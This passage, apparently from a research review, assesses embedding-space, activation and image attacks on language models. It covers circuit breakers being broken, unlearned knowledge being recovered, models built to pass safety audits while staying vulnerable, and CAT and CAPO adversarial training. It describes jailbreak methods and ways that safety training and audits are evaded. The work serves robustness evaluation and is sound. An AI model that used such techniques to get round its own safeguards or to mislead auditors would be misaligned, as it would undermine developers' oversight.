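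Llama 3 with circuit breakers is therefore the clearest case for the view. A tester who ran only those three text attacks would have recorded no failures, while the embedding search found one for every request. That search ran for 2,000 rounds instead of the usual 200 but still used far less compute than the text attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues' universal attacks are a good check on whether the vectors themselves dictate the harmful answer. The researchers optimised one shared set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and tried it on the other half. It drew harmful answers to 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama 2, 97.5% for Mistral with circuit breakers and 96.25% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Vectors fixed before the test can't contain an answer to a request that played no part in the search, so the content must have come from the model. The researchers did not check whether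 that content was correct.

They also found an indirect way to turn embedding attacks into text attacks. Converting the optimised vectors to their nearest tokens did not produce a working attack. But when they put Llama 2 under a universal embedding attack and asked it to write text attacks, those attacks succeeded on 43.6% of unseen requests, with 200 tries for each. Without the embedding attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write them.

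### The comparison with fine-tuning

The usual way to strip safety training from an open-weight model is to fine-tune it on harmful examples. In their preprint, Schwinn and colleagues instead optimised a shared set of vectors on 130 requests, and it succeeded on 93.6% of the remaining 390 after 90 rounds. A copy of Llama 2 that they fine-tuned for 50 steps on 100 conversations with low harmlessness scores complied with 88.8%.

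The 4.8-point lead depends on when the search stops. After all 200 rounds, the success rate on unseen requests ranged from 66.9% to 89.7%, depending on the number of vectors. The published version reports 91.6% for the shared vectors and 88.8% for fine-tuning, the same fine-tuning figure as in the preprint. The requests and the judge both changed between the two versions, so the repeated figure is either a coincidence or was carried over.

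Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared attacks more evenly. They tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, running 40 trials of each attack on each model to find the best settings. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, and rated the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. Standard harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, and the strongest variant averaged 0.84. The embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

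Embedding attacks don't seem to remove safety training more effectively than properly tuned fine-tuning does. They may still be a more informative test of the model as released, because they leave its weights unchanged, while fine-tuning alters the weights and could teach the model something new.

### Recovering deleted knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to delete particular knowledge from a model, for example about biological weapons or a copyrighted book. Its failures are easier to check than those of refusal training, because questions that test knowledge have right answers, while it is hard to say what a refusing model would otherwise have answered. If an attack recovers the right answers and its search had no access to them, the knowledge was probably still in the model.

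Schwinn and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and searched for vectors that would make the model begin its reply with a confident phrase that did not reveal the answer. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. Under the embedding attack, the unlearned model reached 30.9%, so the attack seems to have recovered nearly all that unlearning had removed.

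However, the 34.5% and 3.6% come from one answer per question, while the 30.9% includes every question for which the right answer appeared at any point in the search. This includes answers found only in text decoded from the model's intermediate layers, which users never see. When the researchers counted only the final layer's normal output, the best result was 25.5%.

As a fairer baseline in the same work, Schwinn and colleagues asked the unlearned model each question 100 times in plain text, with more randomness in its word choices, and counted a question as answered if any response was correct. This recovered 27.8% of the answers, more than the embedding attack recovered from the model's normal output.

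| Model and method | Answers counted per question | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, plain text | one | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain text | one | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, plain text | any of 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack, final layer | any during the search | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack, all layers | any during the search | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack and repeated sampling | any | 38.2% |

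Each of the 55 questions is worth 1.8 percentage points, so the gap between 27.8% and 30.9% is about two questions. The score in the last row is higher than the original model's, which suggests that the scoring rules differ. Measuring how much knowledge survived would require giving the original model as many attempts as the unlearned one.

The best evidence for the embedding attack is its success rate per attempt. When an attack triggered the confident opening, the answer was right 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for ordinary sampling. That makes the attack a more efficient probe, although the 9.7% leaves out attacks that failed to trigger the opening. The surviving knowledge was also patchy. If every question had had a 3.6% chance of a correct answer on each sampling try, 100 independent tries would have recovered about 97% of the answers. Instead, the model must have answered a few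 questions fairly often and most of them never.

In this experiment, a text test missed the surviving knowledge when it asked each question only once, but repeating the questions was enough to find most of what the embedding attack found.

Schwinn and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors whom no model could have read about before. They trained Llama 2 on the material, used two methods to make it unlearn part of what it had learned, and measured how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. The embedding attack raised the overlap score from at most 0.28 to at least 0.49. This is suggestive, but an answer with the wrong facts can still share words with the correct one if it is a fluent sentence of the right kind.

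A model that never learned the material is a useful control. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included this control in a test on TOFU, which counted how many optimised vectors each model needed to produce the correct answer. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 if it had never seen the material, 2.95 if it had learned it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning by one of seven methods. None of the differences was statistically significant. Ten vectors could even make a model output more than 400 random characters.

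This is a serious problem for the forum post's proposal to measure distance by counting vectors. If it takes as many vectors to produce a fact the model never learned as one it did, the count reflects the power of the search rather than the model's knowledge. The objection to Schwinn and colleagues is weaker, because Chen and colleagues optimised their vectors towards the exact answer. A search optimised only towards "Sure, the answer is" gets no information about an invented author's name.

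Che and colleagues guarded against the same problem by using only universal attacks, optimised to work for any question. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B and measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The original model scored 70%, and the unlearned versions scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The best of five text attacks raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. The best of six attacks on the model's weights or internal state raised them to between 57% and 71% for seven of the methods. The model from the eighth method reached only 36%, but it had trouble writing fluently.

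This is good evidence that text attacks can badly underestimate how much knowledge a model retains, but it supports embedding tests less directly because fine-tuning was especially effective at recovering that knowledge.

### The audit gap

The unbounded searches show that harmful answers are reachable, but not how large a perturbation is needed to reach them. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged in their preprint that they had not examined whether this size is related to the model's robustness. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues addressed the question of size by studying small, bounded changes. They define the audit gap as the difference between the safety that ordinary tests can certify and the weakness that an intervention on the model reveals, and they set out to prove that it can exist by building models that have one.

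They began with three small safety-trained models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They fine-tuned a copy of each to behave like the original in normal use but comply with harmful requests whenever they added one fixed vector to its activations at a middle layer. The vector points from the original's typical activations towards those of an openly harmful copy and is 6% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

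Jiang and colleagues call the results dissociated models, and first tested them without intervening. On 60 direct harmful requests, the dissociated models complied no more often than their bases, and the dissociated Qwen complied with 5%, compared with 13% for its base. The dissociated models also answered harmless questions about as often as their bases and got the same seven factual questions right. The researchers then wrapped 15 harmful requests in simple jailbreaks, such as a claim that the question was for academic research. The dissociated Llama complied with five of these, while its base complied with none. The dissociated Gemma did slightly better than its base, and the dissociated Qwen did almost the same as its base.

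They then applied a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They had trained it on the base model to tell refusals from compliant answers, and it separated the two almost perfectly in both the base and dissociated models. The probe uses activations recorded while the model processes an answer, so it detects whether that answer is a refusal, not how close the model came to giving a different one.

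The difference is visible elsewhere in the model. Jiang and colleagues measured where the activation for the last token of the prompt fell on a line from the base model at 0 to the harmful copy at 1. At the middle layer, the dissociated models' activations were at 0.98 or 0.99, even on requests the models went on to refuse. By the final layer, the activations had moved most of the way back towards the base. However, an outside auditor couldn't draw this line without first training a harmful copy.

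The main test used projected gradient descent to search for changes at the middle layer, with the same 6% budget as the fixed vector but without access to the vector's direction. The researchers ran it on 100 harmful requests and compared the results with those from random changes of the same length.

| Share of requests with a harmful answer | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
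| Base, directed change | 3% | 9% | 48% |
| Dissociated, directed change | 54% | 86% | 82% |
| Base, random change | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Dissociated, random change | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The dissociated models became harmful far more often than their bases, and only when perturbed in particular directions. The Latent Vulnerability Score, which relates the loss of harmlessness to the size of the perturbation, was also 2.5 to 3.1 times as high at that layer. For Qwen, however, the difference between the paired prompts was too uncertain to rule out zero.

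The researchers had an advantage over an outside auditor because they knew which layer to attack. When they pushed the dissociated Gemma along the harmful direction by 6%, compliance rose from 0% to 96% at layer 13 but did not rise at any other layer they tried.

Two further experiments suggest that the weakness is more than a response to one memorised vector. In the first, Jiang and colleagues copied the dissociated models' middle-layer activations into the unmodified base models. The base models then gave harmful answers to 17% of requests for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% with their own activations. In the second, they fine-tuned both sets of models on harmful data. The dissociated models reached 80% compliance within 5 steps, while the base models needed between 10 and 25. The dissociated models also reached 80% first when the harmful data came from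 a source not used in building the models, although the dissociated Gemma then took about 13 steps.

### Would a better text test have found it?

Jiang and colleagues show that some text tests miss this kind of weakness, but their tests were easy. They kept the jailbreaks simple to find out whether a dissociated model was trivially easy to break. Fifteen prompts are also too few to tell whether the dissociated Llama's five failures against none were chance, as the researchers argue, or an early sign of a real difference.

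GCG, a stronger text attack, suggests that the difference between the two Llama models is real. On 25 new requests, it drew harmful answers to 52% from the dissociated model and 16% from the base. Among the runs that reached the target phrase, the median was 21 steps for the dissociated model and 166 for the base. Text was therefore enough to expose the weakness in the only model family tested with an optimised text attack. The internal search was more sensitive, with 86% against 9%, though it used different requests.

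A more modest version of the view remains, which is that fixed lists of prompts can fail to reveal that a model is close to producing harmful output, and an optimised attack on text or embeddings may reveal it. Searching over embeddings takes less compute than searching over text and is less likely to fail simply because the search got stuck.

The study is also weak support for perturbing embeddings in particular, because its main results all come from a middle layer. Jiang and colleagues included the embeddings when they measured vulnerability at different depths. The dissociated models' scores there reached 25.4 for Llama and 20.5 for Qwen but stayed below 1 for Gemma. At the middle layer, under the intermediate of the study's three budgets, the scores were 0.71 for Llama, 0.22 for Qwen and 0.56 for Gemma. Jiang and colleagues dismissed the high embedding scores for Llama and Qwen as an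 artefact of embedding scale.

Scale may explain the size of the scores, but a score above zero still means that the answers became less harmless. The reward model that rated the answers could have given them lower ratings for reasons other than harmful compliance, so the scores neither establish a weakness at the embedding layer nor rule one out.

### What an existence proof shows about ordinary models

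The dissociated models refuse harmful requests, resist simple jailbreaks and look normal to a probe, yet they aren't robust. Passing these tests therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. This matters most when an auditor doesn't trust the developer, who could build such a model deliberately.

The proof doesn't show how common such models are. Jiang and colleagues rewarded their models for complying when the vector was added, which ordinary safety training doesn't do. Ordinary safety training may not prevent the same weakness either, but Jiang and colleagues are explicit that their construction can't show whether the weakness arises by accident in real models. If it rarely does, passing a good set of text tests is still decent evidence that an ordinary model is safe.

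They began to address the empirical question by testing five released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests each. They used the same kind of directed search at a middle layer and also pushed activations along each model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmless and harmful prompts.

| Released model | No change | Directed search | Random control | 6% push along refusal direction | Random push |
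| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (safety training removed) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

None of the four safety-trained models looks like a dissociated model. Only Qwen showed a statistically clear effect, complying with 16 requests under the push along its refusal direction and 8 under a random push. The directed search also raised Qwen's compliance, but the increase could be chance. Jiang and colleagues did not report embedding-layer attacks on these models, so the survey is evidence only about their middle layers.

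The base models that served as controls provide evidence about ordinary models. Qwen 2.5 3B, a normal released model, complied with 13% of direct requests. Its compliance stayed about the same under random changes, at 12%, but rose to 48% under directed changes of the same size. So for roughly a third of the requests, the model refused in ordinary tests but complied after a small directed change, as the nearness argument predicts. Gemma and Llama showed little of this effect, complying with 3% and 9% of requests under directed changes. Ordinary models of similar size can evidently differ a good deal in how close they are to complying, and the difference in their direct compliance is only a weak indication of how much.

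Both bodies of work tested Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and got opposite results. Schwinn and colleagues appended vectors of unlimited size to the input and broke the model on every request. Jiang and colleagues made small changes at a middle layer and never broke it. The attacks also differ in where they act and how long they search, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the size limit. The results are still compatible, because large changes can produce a harmful answer to every request even if small changes produce none.

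## The view that embedding attacks are too strong to be informative

An unlimited embedding search can make Llama 3 with circuit breakers give a harmful answer to every request. Critics give two reasons why this result is not very informative. Users of a hosted model can send it only text, so they can't carry out the attack. An unlimited search also eventually breaks every model, so a 100% success rate can't distinguish a well-defended model from a poorly defended one. Both objections came up in a 2024 dispute over how well circuit breakers work, and one of the people who devised the embedding attack eventually accepted much of the first objection.

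### The argument from access

Embedding attacks feed optimised vectors directly into a model, which a chatbot's text interface doesn't allow. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that researchers usually left these attacks out because most were studying attacks that could work on closed models through such an interface.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, more bluntly called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong" for language models. They still ran it, and elsewhere in the paper they describe attacks on embeddings and activations as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". An unrealistic attack can still be a useful stress test, but only if the search gets close to the worst case, and their search did not.

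Users of a text-only chatbot cannot directly alter its embeddings, so a company deciding which attacks to block can reasonably ignore embedding attacks. But this lack of access does not show that the attacks are uninformative about the model's worst-case behaviour.

### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but if an attack gets past the refusal, the harmful answer is still there to be produced. Zou and colleagues tried to disrupt the production of the answer itself. They compared the model in training with a frozen copy of the original on two sets of text, one containing harmful material and the other ordinary conversations and refusals. If r(x) stands for the frozen copy's activations on a text x and r′(x) for those of the model in training, the loss is

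c₁ · max(0, cos(r(h), r′(h))) + c₂ · ‖r(b) − r′(b)‖₂,

where h is a harmful text and b is a benign one. The first term pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from the original's until the two are perpendicular, and then it drops to zero. The second term keeps the activations on benign text where they were. Over 150 training steps, c₁ falls from α to α/2 while c₂ rises from 0 to α/2, with α set to 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. The training therefore begins by disrupting harmful processing and pays more attention to preserving everything else as it goes on. It took 20 minutes on one GPU for each model. When the finished model starts on a harmful answer, it tends to refuse partway through or break down into nonsense.

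Zou and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3, while scores on standard ability tests stayed almost the same. For the embedding attack, they appended 20 vectors to each request and optimised them to produce an affirmative reply. This attack's success rate fell from 92.1% to 15.7% for Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% for Llama 3.

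Those last figures were remarkable. Researchers had tried for a decade to protect neural networks against attacks on continuous inputs without solving the problem, yet a short training run seemed to stop most attacks that had no size limit.

### The re-evaluation

Image researchers had seen similar results before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defences made the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs. With better search methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

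They also listed signs that should make a reader suspicious. One is an unbounded attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time: "With unbounded distortion, any classifier should have 0% robustness to attack." An attacker who can change a picture of a cat without limit can turn it into a picture of a dog, so if the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) applied this reasoning to circuit breakers. They changed the optimiser and the vectors' starting point in the embedding attack, which Schwinn had helped devise, and its success rate rose above 50% for both models. When they also scored several generations for each request, the rate reached 100%.

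| Embedding attack success | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As Zou and colleagues reported | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Several generations scored as well | 100% | 100% |

The first search may have fallen short because it took too few steps of plain gradient descent. According to the published version of the paper by Zou and colleagues, it started from the embeddings of a row of twenty x's and ran for up to 500 steps. In 2023 experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, following the gradient itself took about ten times as many steps as following only its sign. Circuit breakers may also have hindered the search. Zou and colleagues observed that activations often grow much larger in norm once the breakers trigger, which could easily spoil the search's gradients, though nobody seems to have shown that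 this happened.

About half of the rise came from the better search and half from scoring more answers. Scoring more answers is appropriate for an attacker who has the weights, but it also increases the judge's false positives, and Zou and colleagues had checked their judge's verdicts by hand. The middle row of the table is therefore stronger evidence than the bottom row, and it is enough on its own to refute the original figures.

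There were also hints in the original results that the embedding attack was underperforming. Its success rates on the models without circuit breakers were 92.1% and 80.4%, short of the 100% expected by the standard of Athalye and colleagues. On Mistral with circuit breakers, two automated text attacks that don't use the model's gradients succeeded more often (23.3% and 17.5%) than the embedding attack (15.7%). Athalye and colleagues list that as another symptom, because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. The comparison isn't exact here, since the text attacks could rewrite the whole request and the embedding attack could only add to the end of it.

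Zou and colleagues do not appear to have answered the re-evaluation in print. The version of their paper published at NeurIPS 2024 keeps the 15.7% and 9.6% figures, still describes the attack as unrealistically strong, and does not cite the re-evaluation. It adds the settings of the embedding search, which the preprint had left out.

Other outsiders tested circuit breakers using text alone. The July 2024 post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found that they raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on a set of harmless prompts that deliberately includes requests that sound harmful. On 500 ordinary chat requests, Zou and colleagues had measured a smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Still, a model that refuses more readily will resist more attacks of every kind, so some of the robustness probably came from a lower threshold for refusal. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness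 of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that multi-turn attacks also got past circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so this result shows a gap in the defence's coverage more than it refutes those claims.

### A check on the attack

Schwinn and Geisler concluded that unlimited embedding attacks are unrealistic for closed models but useful as a sanity check on claims about defences. The check tests the attack, and its result is weak evidence about how safe the model is. If a search can't break a model even with complete freedom over the vectors, it is probably a poor search, and its failures under tighter limits or on text deserve little trust. If it reaches a 100% success rate, the optimiser works, and the evaluator can go on to a harder test.

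Image researchers have built a more careful version of the same check. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test that alters a network slightly so that an adversarial input is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack can find it. One defence covered in the paper combined a classifier with a detector for adversarial images and had a reported accuracy of 99% under attack. The original attack did not take the detector into account, and an attack aimed at both parts brought the accuracy below 12%.

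Zou and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in one of their comparisons. As an alternative to circuit breakers, they trained a probe to monitor Llama 3's activations and replace harmful answers with a refusal. The embedding attack then succeeded on 12.2% or 16.8% of requests, depending on the type of probe. But they optimized the attack only against the model, without trying to evade the probe.

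Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that the rule about 100% might not carry over straightforwardly from image classifiers to language models. A classifier has to give every picture some label, and for each label there are pictures that receive it. A language model that never learned how to make a nerve agent may have no input at all that produces a working recipe, so a success rate below 100% could be genuine. It was still reasonable to suspect such a rate for circuit breakers, because 20 minutes of training is unlikely to have erased what the model knew.

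Commenters on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* disagreed about what a robustness test is for. The post had included a text attack that worked on a single example, after attempts with a few different target phrases. One commenter thought this was enough, since a method that promises robustness should be judged by its worst case. Another wanted to know how much harder the defence makes an attacker's job, and would have counted it as a very strong result if GCG needed four times as many runs per success. An unlimited embedding attack helps test the worst case but gives almost no information about how much harder attacks become. Even if a defence made text attacks take a hundred times as much effort, an embedding attack could still succeed 100% of the time, as it would against a model with no defence.

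### Open-weight models and the cost of fine-tuning

The argument from access fails for open-weight models. Schwinn and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that many harmful uses don't require a hosted model. Someone who wants instructions for malicious software, misinformation or a social media troll bot can get them from a model on their own machine. Schwinn and colleagues argue that looking only at text attacks neglects this case.

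Anyone who can alter the embeddings can also fine-tune the weights, so the embedding attack matters only if it gives them something that fine-tuning doesn't. When a commenter asked why fine-tuning wasn't sufficient, someone replying on behalf of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* agreed that fine-tuning is enough for anyone who only wants harmful output from an open model.

In a rough comparison, how an embedding attack's compute compares with fine-tuning's depends heavily on how many steps the attack takes per request. The circuit-breaker training run is a fair guide to the compute needed for a short fine-tuning run on a model of this size. It used 150 steps of 16 examples, or 2,400 examples. In the 2023 experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, the embedding attack needed an average of 8.8 passes through Llama 2 to trigger the target reply. At that rate, 2,400 passes would cover about 270 requests,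 compared with about five at the 500 steps that Zou and colleagues allowed for each request.

So the embedding attack may take less compute for someone with a handful of questions for a weakly defended model, while someone with hundreds of questions, or a well-defended model, would do better to fine-tune once and then use the model normally. But the calculation doesn't account for passes varying in length, and triggering the target reply doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A fine-tuning run can also be much shorter than 150 steps, and reusing one set of vectors across requests removes most of the embedding attack's compute per request. Another advantage of the embedding attack is that it needs no harmful training examples.

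None of this makes embedding attacks a major extra danger for open models. However, *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can put altered embeddings into an open model and redistribute it. The people who run the copy then need no special skill.

### Images and audio

Many hosted models let users upload images or audio even though they don't accept embeddings, so they are less protected than the argument from access suggests. Schwinn and colleagues note that image and audio inputs expose a language model to the familiar weaknesses of continuous inputs.

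Zou and colleagues, for example, tested LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open model that accepts images, on 133 harmful requests that each came with a picture. They used projected gradient descent to alter the pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 32/255. That limit is about an eighth of the full range and four times the limit that Athalye and colleagues used in many of their tests, so the changes were not especially small.

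| Share of requests with a harmful answer | Original picture | Altered picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 77.4% | 91.0% |
| With a written safety instruction | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| With circuit breakers | 2.3% | 14.3% |

In the middle row, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests worked well with the original pictures but had no effect once someone altered them. A tester who used only the original pictures would have concluded that the instruction was very effective.

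A user of a hosted model controls the pixels of an image but can't compute the gradients without the weights, so they would have to develop the image on an open model and hope that it transfers, or estimate the gradients from many queries. Images can also produce only the vectors that the model's image encoder can output, so an attacker has less freedom than someone who writes the vectors directly. A model's failure under an unlimited embedding attack therefore doesn't establish that an image attack would work. But many products now accept images, so it is no longer safe to assume that their users can only send text.

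### Ranking models with bounded attacks

The second objection is right about unbounded attacks. Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% attack success on three ordinary models as well as on the two with circuit breakers, so their results can't be used to rank the models by robustness. The objection is much weaker when the perturbation is bounded.

Let A(ε) be the success rate that a perfect search would achieve with a budget of ε. At ε = 0, it is the share of harmful requests that the model answers without an attack. It can't fall as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. For a model that knows the harmful material, it should approach 100% when the budget is large enough. The curves for such models therefore start at different heights but should converge near 100%, and an unbounded attack measures them only where they have converged.

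In between, the curves can be far apart. For instance, the small directed changes that Jiang and colleagues made at a middle layer broke the ordinary Qwen model far more often than the ordinary Gemma or Llama. The bounded image attack also separates the models in the table above, with success rates of 91.0% against the ordinary model and 14.3% against the one with circuit breakers. The second figure may be too low, because the same researchers' embedding search turned out to be too weak and their image search may have been as well.

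An evaluator can first run the unbounded attack to confirm that its success rate reaches nearly 100%, then restore the limit on perturbation size and compare models. Without the first step, a low success rate may only mean that the search got stuck. Even with this check, the comparison may not produce a single ranking, because a model that resists the attack better under a small limit may do worse under a larger one.

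The effort an attack takes can also distinguish models that all eventually fail. A model that fails after nine passes is different from one that fails after thousands, though the number depends on the optimiser as well as the model, as the circuit-breaker results show.

### Tests of frontier models

No 2026 system card or outside evaluator's report on a frontier model appears to include an adversarial search for embeddings or activations that bypass the model's refusals. Almost all the published evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, so nobody outside the leading laboratories can say how well those laboratories' current models would resist such attacks.

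The gap is understandable. Under the argument from access, a company with a text-only product has little reason to run such a test. Outside evaluators often have no access to the weights, and for open-weight releases fine-tuning is the more obvious threat. These reasons are weaker for models that accept images, and they don't apply to a laboratory that wants to check whether its own text attacks are effective, since it has the weights and the search takes little compute.

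The closest thing to a developer's test is the one Zou and colleagues ran on Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B from the company Gray Swan AI that combines circuit breakers with other controls on the model's activations. Plain requests and eight of the nine attacks had a success rate of 0.0%. The embedding attack, which the testers considered unrealistic, had a success rate of 7.9% even with its weak search. According to a commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, someone jailbroke Cygnet within three hours. This is only one case, but the embedding attack was the only one of the reported tests to show that Cygnet's defenses could fail.

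## The view that embedding perturbations can replace text attacks in training

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, because the model's weights change at every step, and text attacks are slow to find. Several research groups therefore train on perturbed embeddings instead. These perturbations can replace text attacks only if the trained model also resists attacks that users can send as text.

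### Continuous adversarial training

The best-known method is CAT, from Xhonneux and colleagues. It uses a set of harmful requests, each with a harmful reply and a safe one, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". It also uses a set of ordinary conversations. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run ten rounds of projected gradient descent on a harmful request to find a perturbation within the budget ε that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible.
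2. Keep the perturbation in place and adjust the weights so that the safe reply becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
3. In the same batch, train on seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request, without any perturbation.

The next step starts a new search against the new weights. If x is the request's embeddings, y the harmful reply, s the safe reply and a a good answer to an ordinary request u, the training minimises

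−½ log p(s | x + δ) + ½ log p(y | x + δ) − log p(a | u).

The last term, the utility term, is needed because a model can satisfy the other two by refusing everything. In the middle term, the logarithm of the harmful reply's probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss by making a very unlikely reply even less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate the loss and that the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a cut-off for each of the two safety terms, beyond which the term has almost no further effect.

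Their second method, CAPO, builds the limit into the loss. It adapts preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Let p₀ be the probabilities given by the original model, before this training. CAPO computes

h = log [p(s | x + δ) / p(y | x + δ)] − log [p₀(s | x) / p₀(y | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². The quantity h compares how strongly the trained model prefers the safe reply under attack with how strongly the original preferred it without one. With the β of 0.25 that the researchers used for Gemma, the target for h is 2, so the odds in favour of the safe reply should be e², or about 7.4, times the original odds. Overshooting the target raises the loss again. CAPO therefore keeps the model fairly close to the original, and Xhonneux and colleagues could leave out the ordinary conversations.

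### The saving in compute

The natural comparison for CAT and CAPO is R2D2, a training method based on GCG from the researchers who made HarmBench. For every harmful request in a batch, R2D2 runs five steps of GCG, which takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model. CAT and CAPO each need ten forward and ten backward passes. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses about 166 million passes, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000. The widely quoted 299-fold reduction is for CAPO, and the same count gives a reduction of about 700-fold for CAT.

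Counting passes overstates the practical saving, because a computer can run many of GCG's candidate prompts in parallel. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with a related method that needed over 700 times fewer passes. That method used about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which is still a large saving.

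The search may not need ten rounds. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with a single large step per perturbation, which reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-round version. The one-step model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell slightly more than the ten-round model's.

### Resistance to text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with the text attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target model's answers.

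| Attack success rate | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-Mini | none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | none | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
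| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO, but its text and training settings describe CAT.)

GCG and AutoDAN became much less successful on every model, but PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests for Mistral, and CAT made no difference to it on Phi-3-Mini. This may be because PAIR can replace the whole request with a plausible story, while the training covered only small changes around the original wording. Embedding training did work against PAIR on Zephyr and, with CAPO, on Phi-3-Mini. CAPO's advantage on Phi-3-Mini may come partly from training on more attacked examples. According to the paper's compute figures, a CAPO run covers about 23,000 of them and a CAT run about 6,200.

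The test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Another attack in the paper, which puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request, still succeeded on 17.5% of requests against the Phi-3-Mini model with CAPO, down from 85%.

Two checks strengthen the main result. In the first, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but no perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 points for Phi-3-Mini, so the robustness comes from the perturbations rather than the extra refusal training. In the second, they attacked the models trained with perturbations, this time with no limit on perturbation size. The attack broke all of them, which suggests that the training had not simply obfuscated the gradients.

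Training on embedding perturbations worked about as well as training on text attacks when Sheshadri and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 with the same data. R2D2, which trains on GCG text attacks, lowered the success rate of the PAIR attack from 17.7% to 6.5%, while embedding perturbations lowered it to 3.0%. R2D2 did slightly better against GCG itself, which succeeded 0.7% of the time after R2D2 and 1.9% of the time after training on embedding perturbations.

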